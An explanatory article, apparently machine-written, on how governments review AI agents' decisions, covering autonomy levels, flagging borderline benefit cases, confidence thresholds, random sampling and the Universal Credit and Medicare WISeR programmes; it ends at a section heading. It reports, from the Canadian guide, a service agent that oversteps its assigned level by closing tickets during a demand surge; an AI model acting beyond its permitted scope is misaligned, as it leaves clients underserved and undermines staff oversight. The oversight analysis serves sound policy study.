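# Human review of AI agents' decisions in government: flagged cases, random samples, labels and accountability

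## How an AI agent decides a case and when a person looks at it

In human review of AI agents' decisions in government, officials check what an AI system has decided in individual cases, such as renewing a benefit or granting a work permit. Computers have calculated entitlements for decades, but newer software takes a case through several steps, reading the documents, looking up records in other systems and entering a result. Few offices have the staff to check everything this software does, so officials review some cases that are flagged as doubtful and others that are picked at random.

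### What counts as an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal and can act in other systems, for example by changing a record. Official definitions are similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, distinguishes agents from generative AI, which produces content on request, because agents attempt the task themselves by working through a sequence of steps in other digital systems.

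A fixed rule program can also produce outcomes without a person. Its programmers specified every step in advance, such as renewing if the declared income is below the limit and the form is complete. The program always gives the same answer for the same form, and gives none for a form its rules don't cover. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights* (2026) distinguishes this kind of traditional automation from AI agents, in which a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text) helps to plan and route the work.

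A scoring model gives a case a number or a recommendation and leaves the decision to someone else. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing one on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps to pick claims for review, and the department promises that its staff will decide every case. A score can still affect claimants by leading to a review when nothing is wrong with their payments. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a group critical of the trial, found that only 21% of the department's reviews identify a payment error.

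A product's name is a poor guide to how much it does on its own. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal bodies on technology, notes that many AI agents also stop at predictions or recommendations, and it keeps the term "agentic AI" for systems that plan and execute steps on their own. An agent may well contain both older tools, using a rule program for the arithmetic and a scoring model to estimate how doubtful the result is.

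*Agent decision* is the more important term for the person whose case is being decided. It means an outcome for a person or organisation that the agent reaches and that takes effect unless someone stops it. A recommendation, by contrast, has no effect until an official acts on it.

### Four levels of autonomy

The Canadian guide describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1, "assistive", the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. At level 2, "semi-autonomous", it proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3, "high autonomy", it books the meeting from a general instruction, under delegated permissions, then logs what it did and notifies the user. At level 4, "adaptive autonomy", it monitors people's availability, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and passes exceptions to a person.

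In benefits work, a level 1 tool finds the right payslip and rule for a caseworker. At level 2, the software prepares a decision and a letter for the caseworker to approve. Agent decisions begin at level 3, where the software renews the award itself and records the renewal in a log the caseworker can read. At level 4, it would also monitor the claimant's earnings between renewals and adjust the award as they changed.

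The Government of Canada recommends agents mostly for tightly scoped internal work, with accountable public servants making the final decisions. In its example closest to a benefits office, an agent checks incoming applications against eligibility rules and fetches the relevant files. The agent may then summarise or recommend, and it escalates "ambiguous or borderline files" for people to review in full.

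A system can change level without anyone deciding that it should. In one of the guide's cautionary examples, a service agent is meant to draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand it starts closing tickets, because certain reply actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases. The agent was classified as level 2, but this side effect of the software moved it to level 3. The guide recommends withholding the agent's permission to change a ticket's status and pausing it automatically if it tries.

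### One renewal, step by step

In this invented example, an AI agent at a benefits office decides 10,000 renewals of an income-tested benefit each month. One is for a part-time worker whose award is about to run out and who has uploaded two payslips and a tenancy agreement.

The agent first reads the documents and extracts the employer, the pay, the period it covers and the rent. It then checks them against other records, such as the tax authority's earnings data and the office's own payment history. If the payslips show more pay than the tax record, the tax record may be a month behind, or one payslip may include a one-off bonus. A rule program would use whichever figure its programmers had specified, but the agent has to choose a figure or ask the claimant. Most of the possible errors in the decision arise at this point.

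Next, the agent applies the rule, which sets an income limit, an amount for rent and an amount per week. Given the inputs, this is arithmetic. The agent then proposes renewing the award at the same rate, changing the amount or ending the award.

A rule, a score or the agent itself can flag a decision, which sends it to a human reviewer before anything reaches the claimant. In the invented office, 800 of the 10,000 renewals are flagged. By default an outcome doesn't wait for review, but a flagged one is held until an official has looked at it. The reviewer either confirms the outcome or replaces it, which is called an *override*. The reviewer also records a *label*, a verdict on what the agent did, such as "correct", "wrong outcome" or "faulty procedure".

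The other 9,200 renewals take effect without a person reviewing them first. The agent changes the payment record, and the office's system sends the notice. The office later draws 400 of these renewals at random, so each has about a one in 23 chance of being chosen, and reviewers check and label them in the same way. If they find a mistake, the office has to correct a decision that the claimant has already received, and the claimant may have been living on the resulting payments for some weeks.

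The last way a case can reach a person is through the claimant's appeal. The notice tells her the outcome and how to challenge it, and if she appeals, an official looks at the file whether or not it was flagged or sampled. But this depends on her noticing a mistake and wanting it corrected, and a claimant who receives too much has little reason to appeal.

| Route through the office | Renewals a month | When an official looks |
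|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | Before the outcome takes effect |
| Not flagged, drawn at random | 400 | After it has taken effect |
| Not flagged, not drawn | 8,800 | Only if the claimant appeals or an error surfaces some other way |

### Before effect and after effect

Review before effect can prevent harm because the outcome can still change before it reaches the person. But it also delays decisions, including for all the claimants whose flagged outcome was right. If the old award lapses while the file sits in a queue, a correct renewal can arrive too late to pay the rent. Review after effect delays no one because the decision already applies. It can't prevent harm in the case under review, but it can stop the same mistake from recurring and can show the office how well unflagged cases are being decided.

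How easily the office can undo an outcome therefore matters a good deal. The Canadian guide calls for human review or confirmation whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, for example when it approves, spends or updates a record. The only exceptions are actions that have a demonstrably low expected impact and that staff can trivially reverse. Renewing an award for another period at the same rate might just qualify, but ending one would not. The invented office lets 9,200 outcomes a month take effect without human review, which gives the agent far more freedom than the guide advises.

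Officials usually describe human oversight of an agent in terms of a "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the agent drafts or recommends and a person approves or corrects at defined points. With a human *on the loop*, the agent proceeds while a person supervises in real time and can pause or override it. The Digital Transformation Agency adds a mode it calls human *out of the loop*, in which people review actions afterwards through periodic audits and sampling. It recommends having a human in the loop to approve sensitive actions in advance, including payments and entitlements.

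In the invented office, a human is in the loop for the 800 flagged renewals. For the rest, a human is on the loop only if an official watches the agent's work as it happens and could stop it, for example after seeing that terminations have doubled since the morning. The 400 sampled cases count as out of the loop, even though an official reads them all. If a minister told parliament that the office keeps a human in the loop, the statement would be true for 8% of its renewals.

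Staffing pushes offices towards the later kinds of review. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts make keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" (Will, 2026). Another reason to keep reviewing after launch is that earlier testing cannot cover every file that will come in. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, told a conference in June 2026 that agentic AI is "nondeterministic" and can do things its users may not expect, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. Peltier advised testing from the beginning and continuing to sample once the system is in production.

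### How far governments had gone by late 2026

There is little public evidence of AI agents deciding individual cases. Most systems that governments described in 2026 help staff or applicants and leave the decision to an official. Where software does decide, the published accounts rarely make clear whether it is an agent or an older kind of automation.

The broadest US count is in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Forty-one agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, of which 445 were "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. The figures cover every kind of AI and come from the agencies themselves. Agencies might care how a tool is classed because the high-impact label brings a duty to report on testing,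 monitoring and appeals, although more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of that information. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their higher-risk label, more than half of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Government use of AI agents is mostly still at the planning stage. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reports that over half of federal agencies plan pilots of agentic AI, and under a third have an oversight framework in place. According to MeriTalk, Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service and holds a senior post at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said in November 2026 that employees there and at the health department lack agent capabilities at work. Peltier called agentic AI ready for use, but his example of AI already improving the Social Security Administration's work was a chatbot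 that finds policy documents for staff.

The tools closest to benefit decisions also assist people rather than decide cases. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-stamp applications for likely mistakes before payment, because stricter federal rules penalise states that make too many. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors, and a member of Congress passed on employees' complaints that the claims technology was producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). South Korea's AI Government24 pilot recommends services to citizens in conversation, which is separate from deciding their applications. Cognizant's *AI and the future of public services under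 fiscal pressure* (2026), a vendor's blog post that draws on ministry figures, reports that 54.9% of users chose a recommended service and went on to the application.

Kansas may have gone further. After rebuilding its unemployment system, the state uses machines for "auto-adjudication" while staff concentrate on cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which relies on another outlet's reporting. The term could describe a fixed rule program as well as an AI agent.

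The United Arab Emirates has the boldest plan. Press accounts say half of all government services will run on AI agents within two years, and Dubai Media Office's April 2026 statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, confirms this as a target. It quotes the prime minister's aim to move 50% of "sectors and services" to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in phases, but does not define how the half will be counted. The government also says it will assess ministers on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to count generously.

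Progress since then has been more modest than the slogan. In May the task force was still identifying requirements and mechanisms, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reports that the first agents verify data for tax audits, support procurement teams, give customer-service staff information and manage IT services. None of them is described as deciding a person's case.

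In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy that worded the target differently. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, gives the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures. A ministry could meet this target by having staff use agents as helpers, which would not have met the April wording. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls it a strategy for "assistive AI", though this may only be a different translation. Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027, will start with services that include issuing and renewing work permits and passports. It is not yet clear whether Mira will decide those applications or only pass them to the responsible ministry.

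The best evidence of software approving individual requests in the Emirates predates the plan. In December 2025 the labour ministry, MoHRE, described an AI system that sets how many work permits a company may have. It grants initial quotas after verifying eligibility, uses predictive models to approve some requests for more, and refers other cases to a committee. Between February and October it automated about 175,000 of 310,000 requests, or 56%. The processing time for additional quotas that needed no human intervention fell from ten days to one second, so any human check on those approvals has to come after they take effect.

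These are agent decisions in the sense that matters to the company, whatever software makes them. The ministry calls that software a "system", and in another MoHRE announcement uses "agent" for a tool that verifies identity cards, passports and contracts. Like the invented office, the quota system splits its cases between machine and people. A large difference is that the ministry mentions only automatic approvals, while a benefits agent may also cut or end a payment. The ministry also credits the quota system with "self-learning", so approvals from February may be a poor guide to those in October. The quota announcement gives volumes and processing times but no error rate, and it does not mention any later check on the approvals.

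## Which decisions count as borderline and how they are flagged

An office that has people review only part of its agent's work usually wants them to see the doubtful decisions. The Government of Canada advises escalating "ambiguous or borderline files" without defining either word. Officials may call a case borderline because a document is missing, the rule is vague, the claimant is just over a limit or a mistake would be disastrous. These reasons are worth distinguishing because a reviewer can respond differently to each, and some of the cases aren't doubtful at all.

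### What makes a decision borderline

A decision is borderline if competent officials with the same file could reasonably disagree about it, or if the facts on file are not enough to decide it.

Missing or conflicting facts can make a decision borderline even when the rule is simple. In the invented benefits office, the part-time worker's payslips show more pay than her tax record. Neither the agent nor a reviewer can work out her award until someone finds out whether the difference is a one-off bonus. It makes sense to ask her or her employer, and an agent can often do that itself, which leaves reviewers free for cases where their judgement would help.

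When a rule is open to interpretation, agreeing on the facts may not be enough to decide a case. Suppose the worker lets her sister sleep on the sofa four nights a week, and claimants who share a household get a lower rate. Two experienced officials could disagree about whether this is a shared household, and more evidence about the sister's stays wouldn't settle it. Someone with the authority to set an interpretation could resolve the question, and that interpretation should then apply to every similar file. If 30 reviewers each interpret the rule for one such file, claimants in the same position may get different awards.

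A real example comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), an experiment at University College London in which a language model sorted British parliamentary questions by topic. In March 2006 an MP spoke about women with violent partners and a local refuge that was short of money, and asked the prime minister for help. Human coders had filed the question under law and crime. Five versions of the model's setup agreed with them, and three chose social welfare. Each topic covers part of the question, but the coding scheme allows only one.

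A case close to a numerical limit is borderline only if the figure is uncertain or the law allows discretion near the limit. If a claimant's income is known to be one pound over the limit and the law allows no discretion, every competent official would refuse the claim, even if the result seems harsh. If the income figure could be off by £20 either way, a claimant recorded as one pound over might well qualify, but one recorded as £300 over would not. An office that flags every case within a fixed distance of the limit will therefore send its reviewers many files with only one possible answer.

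High stakes don't make a decision borderline either. Suppose a city's housing agent proposes to evict a tenant who has paid no rent for 14 months, has answered no letters and has no defence under the rules. The decision may be clear, but the city can't give the tenant's home back if the agent has overlooked something. That is a good reason for a person to check the file and confirm that every step was right. The Canadian guide deals with stakes separately, in its advice on when people should confirm an agent's actions.

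Some decisions are wrong without being borderline. Suppose the agent reads a four-weekly payslip as monthly and multiplies by 12 instead of 13, understating the claimant's yearly pay by about 8%. Any official who looked at the payslip would see the mistake. But nothing about the case looks doubtful, because the document is clean, the rule is clear and the agent reached a definite answer.

People make mistakes of this kind too. In February 2026, the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, partly because its own guidance was flawed. Staff who follow faulty guidance have little reason to hesitate over a case. An agent with the same guidance could repeat the error in every file with high confidence.

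### What can trigger a flag

An office can't directly observe whether a decision is borderline or wrong, so it relies on signals. The simplest is a rule trigger, a condition that staff write in advance. The invented office might flag a renewal when the payslips and the tax record differ by more than 10%, when a document is missing or when the outcome ends an award. Staff can explain such a trigger to a claimant and check that it works. Triggers also suit high-stakes decisions, because the office knows beforehand which outcomes are serious. But they catch only problems that staff anticipated.

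A model score is a number meant to show how likely the agent's answer is to be right. As a language model generates text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and software can turn those probabilities into a score. The office can also ask the model to rate or check its own answer, or train a separate model to predict errors. A score can reflect combinations of small oddities that no one would write a rule for, but staff may struggle to explain why one file scored 0.91 and another 0.97.

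The office can also have the agent decide the same file several times and flag the file if the answers differ. Even with identical settings, a language model can give different answers to the same input. Yorke ran one setup five times on 1,200 questions, with the setting for random variation at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once. Cases like these may be good candidates for review, though five runs cost roughly five times as much as one. If the agent misreads the payslip the same way every time, the answers will all be wrong but won't differ, so this method won't flag the file.

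Unfamiliarity is another reason to flag a file. A payslip from a new kind of employer or a claim made the week after a rule change may be unlike anything in the agent's tests, so the usual score may mean little. But many unfamiliar files are easy to decide, and some groups of people have them more often than others. An agent tested mostly on domestic documents could delay a large share of recent migrants' renewals even if nothing was wrong with any of them.

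Finally, the agent can ask for help. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model for making fast decisions, distinguishes this from a score threshold. The model learns in training when to answer "I don't know". With a threshold, the model answers and the office then decides whether the score is high enough. An office can use both, reviewing every "I don't know" and any other answer that scores too low. The threshold is easier to adjust because the model doesn't have to change. But if an agent's request names the problem, such as two conflicting dates, the reviewer knows where to start.

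### Accepting some answers and deferring the rest

Researchers call the threshold arrangement *selective classification*. The office accepts answers that score at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on a "reject option", which weighed the harm of an error against the harm of declining to answer.

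Two quantities describe how a threshold performs. *Coverage* is the share of decisions that the office accepts without review, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them:

coverage = accepted decisions ÷ all decisions

selective risk = wrong accepted decisions ÷ accepted decisions

In the invented office, the agent decides 9,200 of 10,000 renewals without flagging them, so its coverage is 92%. The office can't calculate the selective risk, which is the error rate among those 9,200, from the flagged cases, so it also needs a random sample of the unflagged cases.

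Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the score helps predict which answers are right; otherwise it only gives reviewers more work. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as choosing a threshold that keeps risk within a limit while the system answers as many questions as possible.

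The choice of score can make a large difference. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores using small open Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. One score was built from the probabilities of the answer's words, and the other came from having the same model check its answer. On school science questions, when the 7-billion-parameter model answered the 80% of questions with the highest scores, self-checking cut its error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. To keep its error rate at or below 10%, the model could answer under 1% of the questions with the word-based score and 46% with self-checking.

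The advantage did not carry over well to another test, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. At the same 80% coverage, self-checking cut the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different word-based score did better, at 37.5%. According to the paper, self-checking can do harm where it gives wrong answers relatively high confidence. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to a current agent's. But a benefits office would be unwise to assume that a score that works on earnings will also work on tenancy agreements.

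Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the decisions are right, so that about 90% of decisions with a score of 0.9 are correct. Even if every score is too high, the office can still use the scores to pick out the 800 most doubtful renewals, as long as wrong decisions tend to score lower than right ones. It needs calibration to read the scores as probabilities, for instance to predict how many errors will get through.

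Even with a calibrated score, the right threshold is uncertain because the office has to choose it using a limited number of past cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate statistical question. Suppose officials check 300 past decisions that a proposed threshold would have let through and find six errors. The observed error rate is 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be almost 4%. An office that wants to stay under 3% should choose a stricter threshold or check more cases.

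*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a procedure for setting the threshold. For each possible threshold, the procedure estimates the error rate among accepted answers, using cases whose correct answers are known, and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this total below the target error rate. The method works with any score, but a score that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones will leave few answers above the threshold. The method also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which can suddenly stop being true when benefit rules change.

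Coverage, the share of cases an agent answers itself, also matters when an office compares products. A supplier might report that its agent makes fewer mistakes because it has learned to ask for help, when in fact the agent asks more often and answers only the easiest cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares models trained to abstain with simple thresholds by adjusting the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates.

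Selective classification flags cases based only on whether the machine is likely to be wrong, while *learning to defer* also factors in whether a person is likely to do better. A blurred photograph of a payslip and a payslip with a page missing might get the same low score, but a reviewer can probably read the blurred one and can't supply the missing page. A system that learns to defer would send the reviewer the blurred payslip. Training it requires records of how reviewers decided similar cases and whether they were right, which an office may not have.

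*READY or Not* (2026), which concerns companies that deploy agents, draws on both approaches. It evaluates the agent and its reviewers as one system, by how reliable the outcomes are after human review and at what cost. This seems the right test for a public office too, because a threshold that sends reviewers all the hardest cases achieves little if they can't solve them.

### When a review is worth its cost

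An office can estimate how doubtful a decision must be to justify a review. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision does, *r* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and *C* the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses do harm, so the expected harm falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. The review therefore prevents *p* × *r* × *H* of harm on average. It pays when this is more than it costs:

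*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *H*)

Suppose that in the invented office a review costs 100, a wrong decision causes 2,000 in harm and reviewers catch 70% of errors. A review then breaks even when the chance of error is 100 ÷ (0.7 × 2,000), or about 7%, so the office should flag any renewal with a higher chance of being wrong. With a calibrated confidence score, that means flagging renewals that score below about 0.93.

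If reviewers caught every error, the break-even point would fall to 5%. If they caught only 35%, it would rise to about 14%, and the office should send them fewer cases, because each review would prevent less harm for the same money. The office would probably gain more from finding out why its reviewers miss so many errors.

By the same formula, if a wrongful eviction does 50,000 of harm, a review that costs 100 is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about 0.3%, so a person should probably look at nearly every eviction, including the clear ones. If a mistake does only 50 of harm, the same review isn't justified however likely the error is. A single threshold for every kind of decision is therefore hard to defend. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models, combining an estimate of confidence with the values placed on answering and abstaining.

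The simple calculation leaves out the harm done when reviewers replace a right outcome with a wrong one. If they do this to 2% of correct decisions, and each error again does 2,000 of harm, the break-even probability rises from about 7% to nearly 10%. Reviewing decisions before they take effect also makes every flagged claimant wait, so an office should include harms such as late rent payments in the calculation, even though they don't appear in the staffing budget.

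Reviewing the 800 flagged renewals costs the invented office 80,000 a month. The reviews pay for themselves if 57 of the decisions are wrong, of which reviewers would catch about 40. But if the 200 most doubtful files contain nearly all the errors, reviewing the other 600 costs more than it saves. The error rate among decisions that only just qualified for a flag is therefore more useful than the average across all 800. If more than 800 renewals exceed the break-even point, the office should hire more reviewers or give priority to the files where review would prevent the most harm.

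Putting a number on harm is a political choice as much as a statistical one. An agency that counts only its own losses would count almost no harm from wrongly ending an award, since it saves money unless the claimant appeals. It would then flag overpayments and let wrongful terminations through. The formula doesn't help with the misread payslip either, because it depends on the real chance of error, and the agent's score wrongly puts that chance close to zero.

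### The same threshold with very different workloads

Yorke's experiment shows that the source of a score can matter a lot. Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, and Yorke counted the model's answer as correct if it matched their label.

The experiment compared eight configurations of the same model. The default included full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples. Others left out the examples, added a request for reasoning before the label, included the historical period or the speaker's party, or allowed free-text answers. A public body could reasonably have chosen any of them. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from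 different configurations.

Yorke then applied a hypothetical review rule that flagged any answer with a score below 0.99. With the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers. The unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so the score helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%. The unflagged answers were then 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% overall, so the flags made almost no difference. Across all eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

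In an invented office with 10,000 renewals a month, that range would mean between 90 and 4,100 flags a month. The office's reviewers now handle 800. With 90 flags, they would have little to do while nearly every error took effect, and with 4,100, thousands of claimants would be waiting.

Yorke cautions that the score may not reflect a model's confidence in its final label when the model writes out its reasoning first. The score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one selected position in its output, and that position may come before the final answer. The score also wasn't a calibrated probability of being correct. Yorke therefore doesn't conclude that reasoning makes models more confident.

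The caveat limits what the experiment shows about language models, but arguably makes the result more worrying for a public office. An office could set its threshold with one configuration and later accept an update that makes the agent reason before it answers. Measured accuracy would barely change, but the flags could almost disappear for purely technical reasons. To catch this, the office would need someone who monitors the share of decisions flagged and knows how the software calculates the score.

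Yorke also kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, as an office might do if it flagged every disagreement. This left 908 of 1,199 questions and raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. It removed fewer questions than the score threshold did and raised accuracy less, so the figures don't show which signal is better. A supplier who reported only the 79% would overstate the classifier's accuracy on the full set of questions.

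Agreement among the configurations was also a poor guide to whether their labels matched the human coders' on some topics. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label, but the human coders had given a different one. The problem was especially bad on public lands, where the model's labels differed from the coders' in 440 of 480 cases, yet all eight configurations agreed on half of the 60 questions. They must therefore have agreed on a label the coders had not chosen for at least 25 of those roughly 30 questions. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a review system that flagged only disagreements between configurations would not have sent these questions to a person to check.

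The experiment tested one fairly old model on one task, sorting parliamentary questions, which is very different from deciding benefits. No reviewers took part, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught. Each of the other configurations disagreed with the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels, compared with an average of 2.78% between identical runs. But the identical runs were done about five months later, so changes to the model may account for some of that gap. The 0.9% to 41.0% range is a poor estimate of what a current benefits agent would do, but it is good evidence that a threshold of 0.99 can't be interpreted until someone has tested it on the system in use.

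Official rules leave much of this testing to the organisations concerned. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight. One UK framework recommends testing the triggers that hand cases to people. The documents do not consistently require anyone to report how changes to a system affect which cases people review. Yorke suggests that public bodies keep a short record of the version tested, the cases excluded and the review rule, but has not tested whether this would help.

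### Flagging a decision and flagging a claimant

A flag on an agent's decision means the office may have made a mistake, whereas a flag on a claimant usually means the claimant may have. Britain's Universal Credit trial flags claimants, with software choosing whom to investigate before staff decide each case.

A case review places a burden on the claimant, who has to go through it herself. When an official only checks the agent's arithmetic, she may never know about it unless the check delays her payment. The research mentioned earlier found payment errors in only 21% of reviews, which implies that about four in five reviewed claimants go through the process without any error being found. A rate of 21% would easily pass the invented office's 7% test, but that test includes only what a review costs the office. It should also include the claimant's time and worry.

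According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, as reported by IBTimes UK, the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model does the same. The department says that the trial operates under equality standards and that it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. It also credits the wider review programme with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

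Banks now flag claimants as well. The Department for Work and Pensions' press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* (October 2026) describes the first use of a power to have banks identify accounts whose holders may have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. According to the release, a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". This warning is sensible, though the release opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice.

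An office with good tools for flagging claimants may still do little to find its own mistakes. The Public Accounts Committee found that the department's work on the root causes of fraud and error had focused on claimants. Meanwhile, official error, which flags on decisions might catch, rose in a year from £1.1 billion to £1.2 billion in underpayments and from £0.8 billion to £1 billion in overpayments.

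In practice, the two kinds of flag can have similar effects. If foreign payslips or three part-time jobs lower the agent's score, flagging low-scoring decisions will repeatedly delay the same kinds of claimants. The office should therefore compare how often it flags different groups, even when its only aim is to check the agent.

### Sending only refusals to a person

Some offices send every refusal to a person and let approvals through, so they don't have to measure how doubtful each decision is. The rule is easy to explain, and applicants who qualify get a quick answer. It also makes sense if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval.

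Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing this arrangement on a large scale. Its WISeR model began in six states in January 2026 and covers 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal injections for pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have their claim reviewed before payment. Private technology companies use AI to assess the requests. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a refusal. Little is public about the software, which may or may not be an agent, but the distinction makes little difference to the patient if no person looks at an approval before it goes out.

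The clinician is less independent than the rule might suggest. The companies employ the clinicians who review refusals, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the companies also earn a share of the savings when a refusal stands, so a reviewer who overturns the software's proposed refusal costs the employer money.

CMS has added several safeguards against this. It audits the companies' decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones and pays nothing for refusals overturned on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, with the company covering the cost of processing each resubmission, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. The strength of these safeguards is open to dispute. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights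 group that sued for the programme's records. A company also keeps its payment for any wrongful refusal that nobody challenges.

Records EFF obtained show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which handles Washington State, refused more than it approved. Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from a group that campaigns to end the programme, reports that a Washington contractor approved 47% of requests up to 30 March. High refusal rates don't prove the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these services for their history of waste.

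A Washington Post analysis, cited in EFF's lawsuit and relayed by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), found that 62% of Texas requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. So more than half of the requests that failed at first were later approved. This suggests that human review changes many outcomes and that the first stage delays many requests that qualify. The same analysis found a national approval rate of 92% for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, but that rate covers a different mix of services.

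The arrangement has also caused delays. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within three months of the launch. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though the limit was three. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and questioned its pattern of refusals. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

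A rule that flags only refusals misses requests that are left undecided. EFF found that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The patient had received neither treatment nor a refusal, so the rule did not trigger a clinician's review. A benefits agent could cause the same problem by asking for another document each time the claimant replies. An office that uses this rule should also flag any case that stays open too long.

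The larger gap is in the review of approvals. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Under the rule, no clinician would have had to look at any of these approvals, and doctors and patients might not have minded. But CMS justifies the programme partly by the pain, bleeding and infection that unnecessary procedures can cause, so by its reasoning a wrongful approval can harm the patient as well as the budget.

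HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the use of care in the six states with the rest of the country before and after the programme's launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Checking refusals won't fully answer that, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, which leaves no refusal to check.

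CMS also plans to exempt some doctors and other providers from review altogether. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that they can qualify for a "gold card" if they make at least ten requests and at least 90% succeed. Like the Universal Credit model, this selects cases by who sent them, but here a good record leads to less checking. With only ten requests, a doctor whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time would still have about a 38% chance of getting at least nine approved. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS intends to add more services, although the programme's current funding runs only until December 11, 2026.

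A benefits office that copied the rule would first have to decide what counts as a refusal. If the part-time worker's rent has gone up and the agent renews her award at the old rate, the computer records an approval, but she gets less than she is owed. If the agent overlooks some of her pay, she gets too much and may later have to repay it. A refusals-only rule would send neither renewal to a person, and a score threshold would also miss them if the agent was confident in its reading of her documents.

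## Why a random sample is needed as well, and what it can show

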